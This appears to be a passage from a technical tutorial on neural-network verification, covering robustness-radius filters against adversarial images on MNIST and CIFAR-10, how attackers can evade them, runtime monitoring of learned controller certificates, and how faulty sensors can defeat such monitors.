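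An exact check took 11 seconds on average for a network with only about 100 neurons, which is too slow for most uses. An incomplete verifier needed less than a second and gave smaller radii, but these still separated right answers from wrong ones. With a fixed threshold, one such check per input is enough. On a larger MNIST network, a threshold of 0.01 gave these results for the first 100 images of each kind:

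| Kind of input | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 3% |
| Misclassified without an attack | 75% |
| Single-step attack, changes of 0.1 | 95% |
| Single-step attack, changes of 0.05 | 100% |
| Two attacks that seek the smallest change | 100% |

The network is right on 98.62% of test images, so out of 10,000 ordinary images, the filter would reject about 104 of the 138 that the network gets wrong and about 296 that it gets right. Accuracy on the accepted images would rise to about 99.6%, but three out of four rejections would be false alarms. On CIFAR-10, where the network was right only 74% of the time, the average radius was 0.0017 both for correctly classified images and for images altered by single-step attacks with changes of 0.1, so the method couldn't tell them apart.

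The perfect scores against the strongest attacks are less reassuring than they look, because those attacks stop as soon as they cross the decision boundary and so produce tiny radii. In the two-input example network, an attack from the origin that stops at (1.01, 0) leaves a radius of 0.01, but one that continues to (1.5, 0) leaves a radius of 0.5. An attacker who knows about the filter can go further past the boundary to get a larger radius. Liu and colleagues raise this concern and suggest also checking whether the radii of recent inputs still follow a normal distribution. But 9 of their 34 networks failed the test for a normal distribution on valid images, and the combined filter made mistakes on adversarial examples when these were mixed with valid images.

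The filter could also easily pass the altered digits that Tramèr and colleagues made, because an answer can have a large radius and still be wrong.

A monitor can check a controller's safety certificate during operation instead of verifying the whole state space in advance. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025), the monitor verifies the certificate only over the states that the system could reach soon. This makes each proof smaller and can reveal a faulty certificate, but the guarantee extends only to the end of the prediction period. The processor must also finish each proof before the system reaches the states being checked.

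*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a statistical monitor that needs no proof at run time. It checks whether the certificate's value changes from step to step as it should, and raises an alarm when the evidence against the certificate is strong enough. The probability of a false alarm in one period of operation stays below a chosen level, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee doesn't limit the probability of missing a fault or the delay before an alarm.

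### When the sensor is wrong

All these checks use the measured state, so a false reading can pass them while the real system is in danger. Suppose the sensor in the one-variable example always reads 0.1 too low. If x is really 2.05, the reading is 1.95 and the monitor reports that the state is inside the invariant set. Two steps later x is 2.11 and the reading is 2.01, so the alarm goes off. The state was already beyond recovery at the first reading, and it exceeds the limit six steps after the alarm.

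If the designer knows that the error is at most 0.1, accepting only readings up to 1.9 ensures that the true state is at most 2. With several state variables, the whole box of possible states around the reading has to fit inside the region, and the proof of invariance should also allow for the controller acting on a wrong reading. Larger errors leave a smaller usable region, so a better sensor can help more than a tighter verifier.

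No margin is large enough if the error is unbounded. Suppose the sensor sticks at 0.5 while x is really 1.1. The controller keeps applying u = −0.5, and x passes 2 after six steps and 3 after eight. The monitor reports a state well inside the region throughout.

A second sensor could reveal this fault, and so could comparing the first sensor's readings with the model's predictions. From 0.5, with u = −0.5, the next reading should be 0.25. If it is 0.5 again, either the sensor or the model is wrong. The fallback then shouldn't depend on the same sensor, since a backup controller that also reads 0.5 would make the same mistake.
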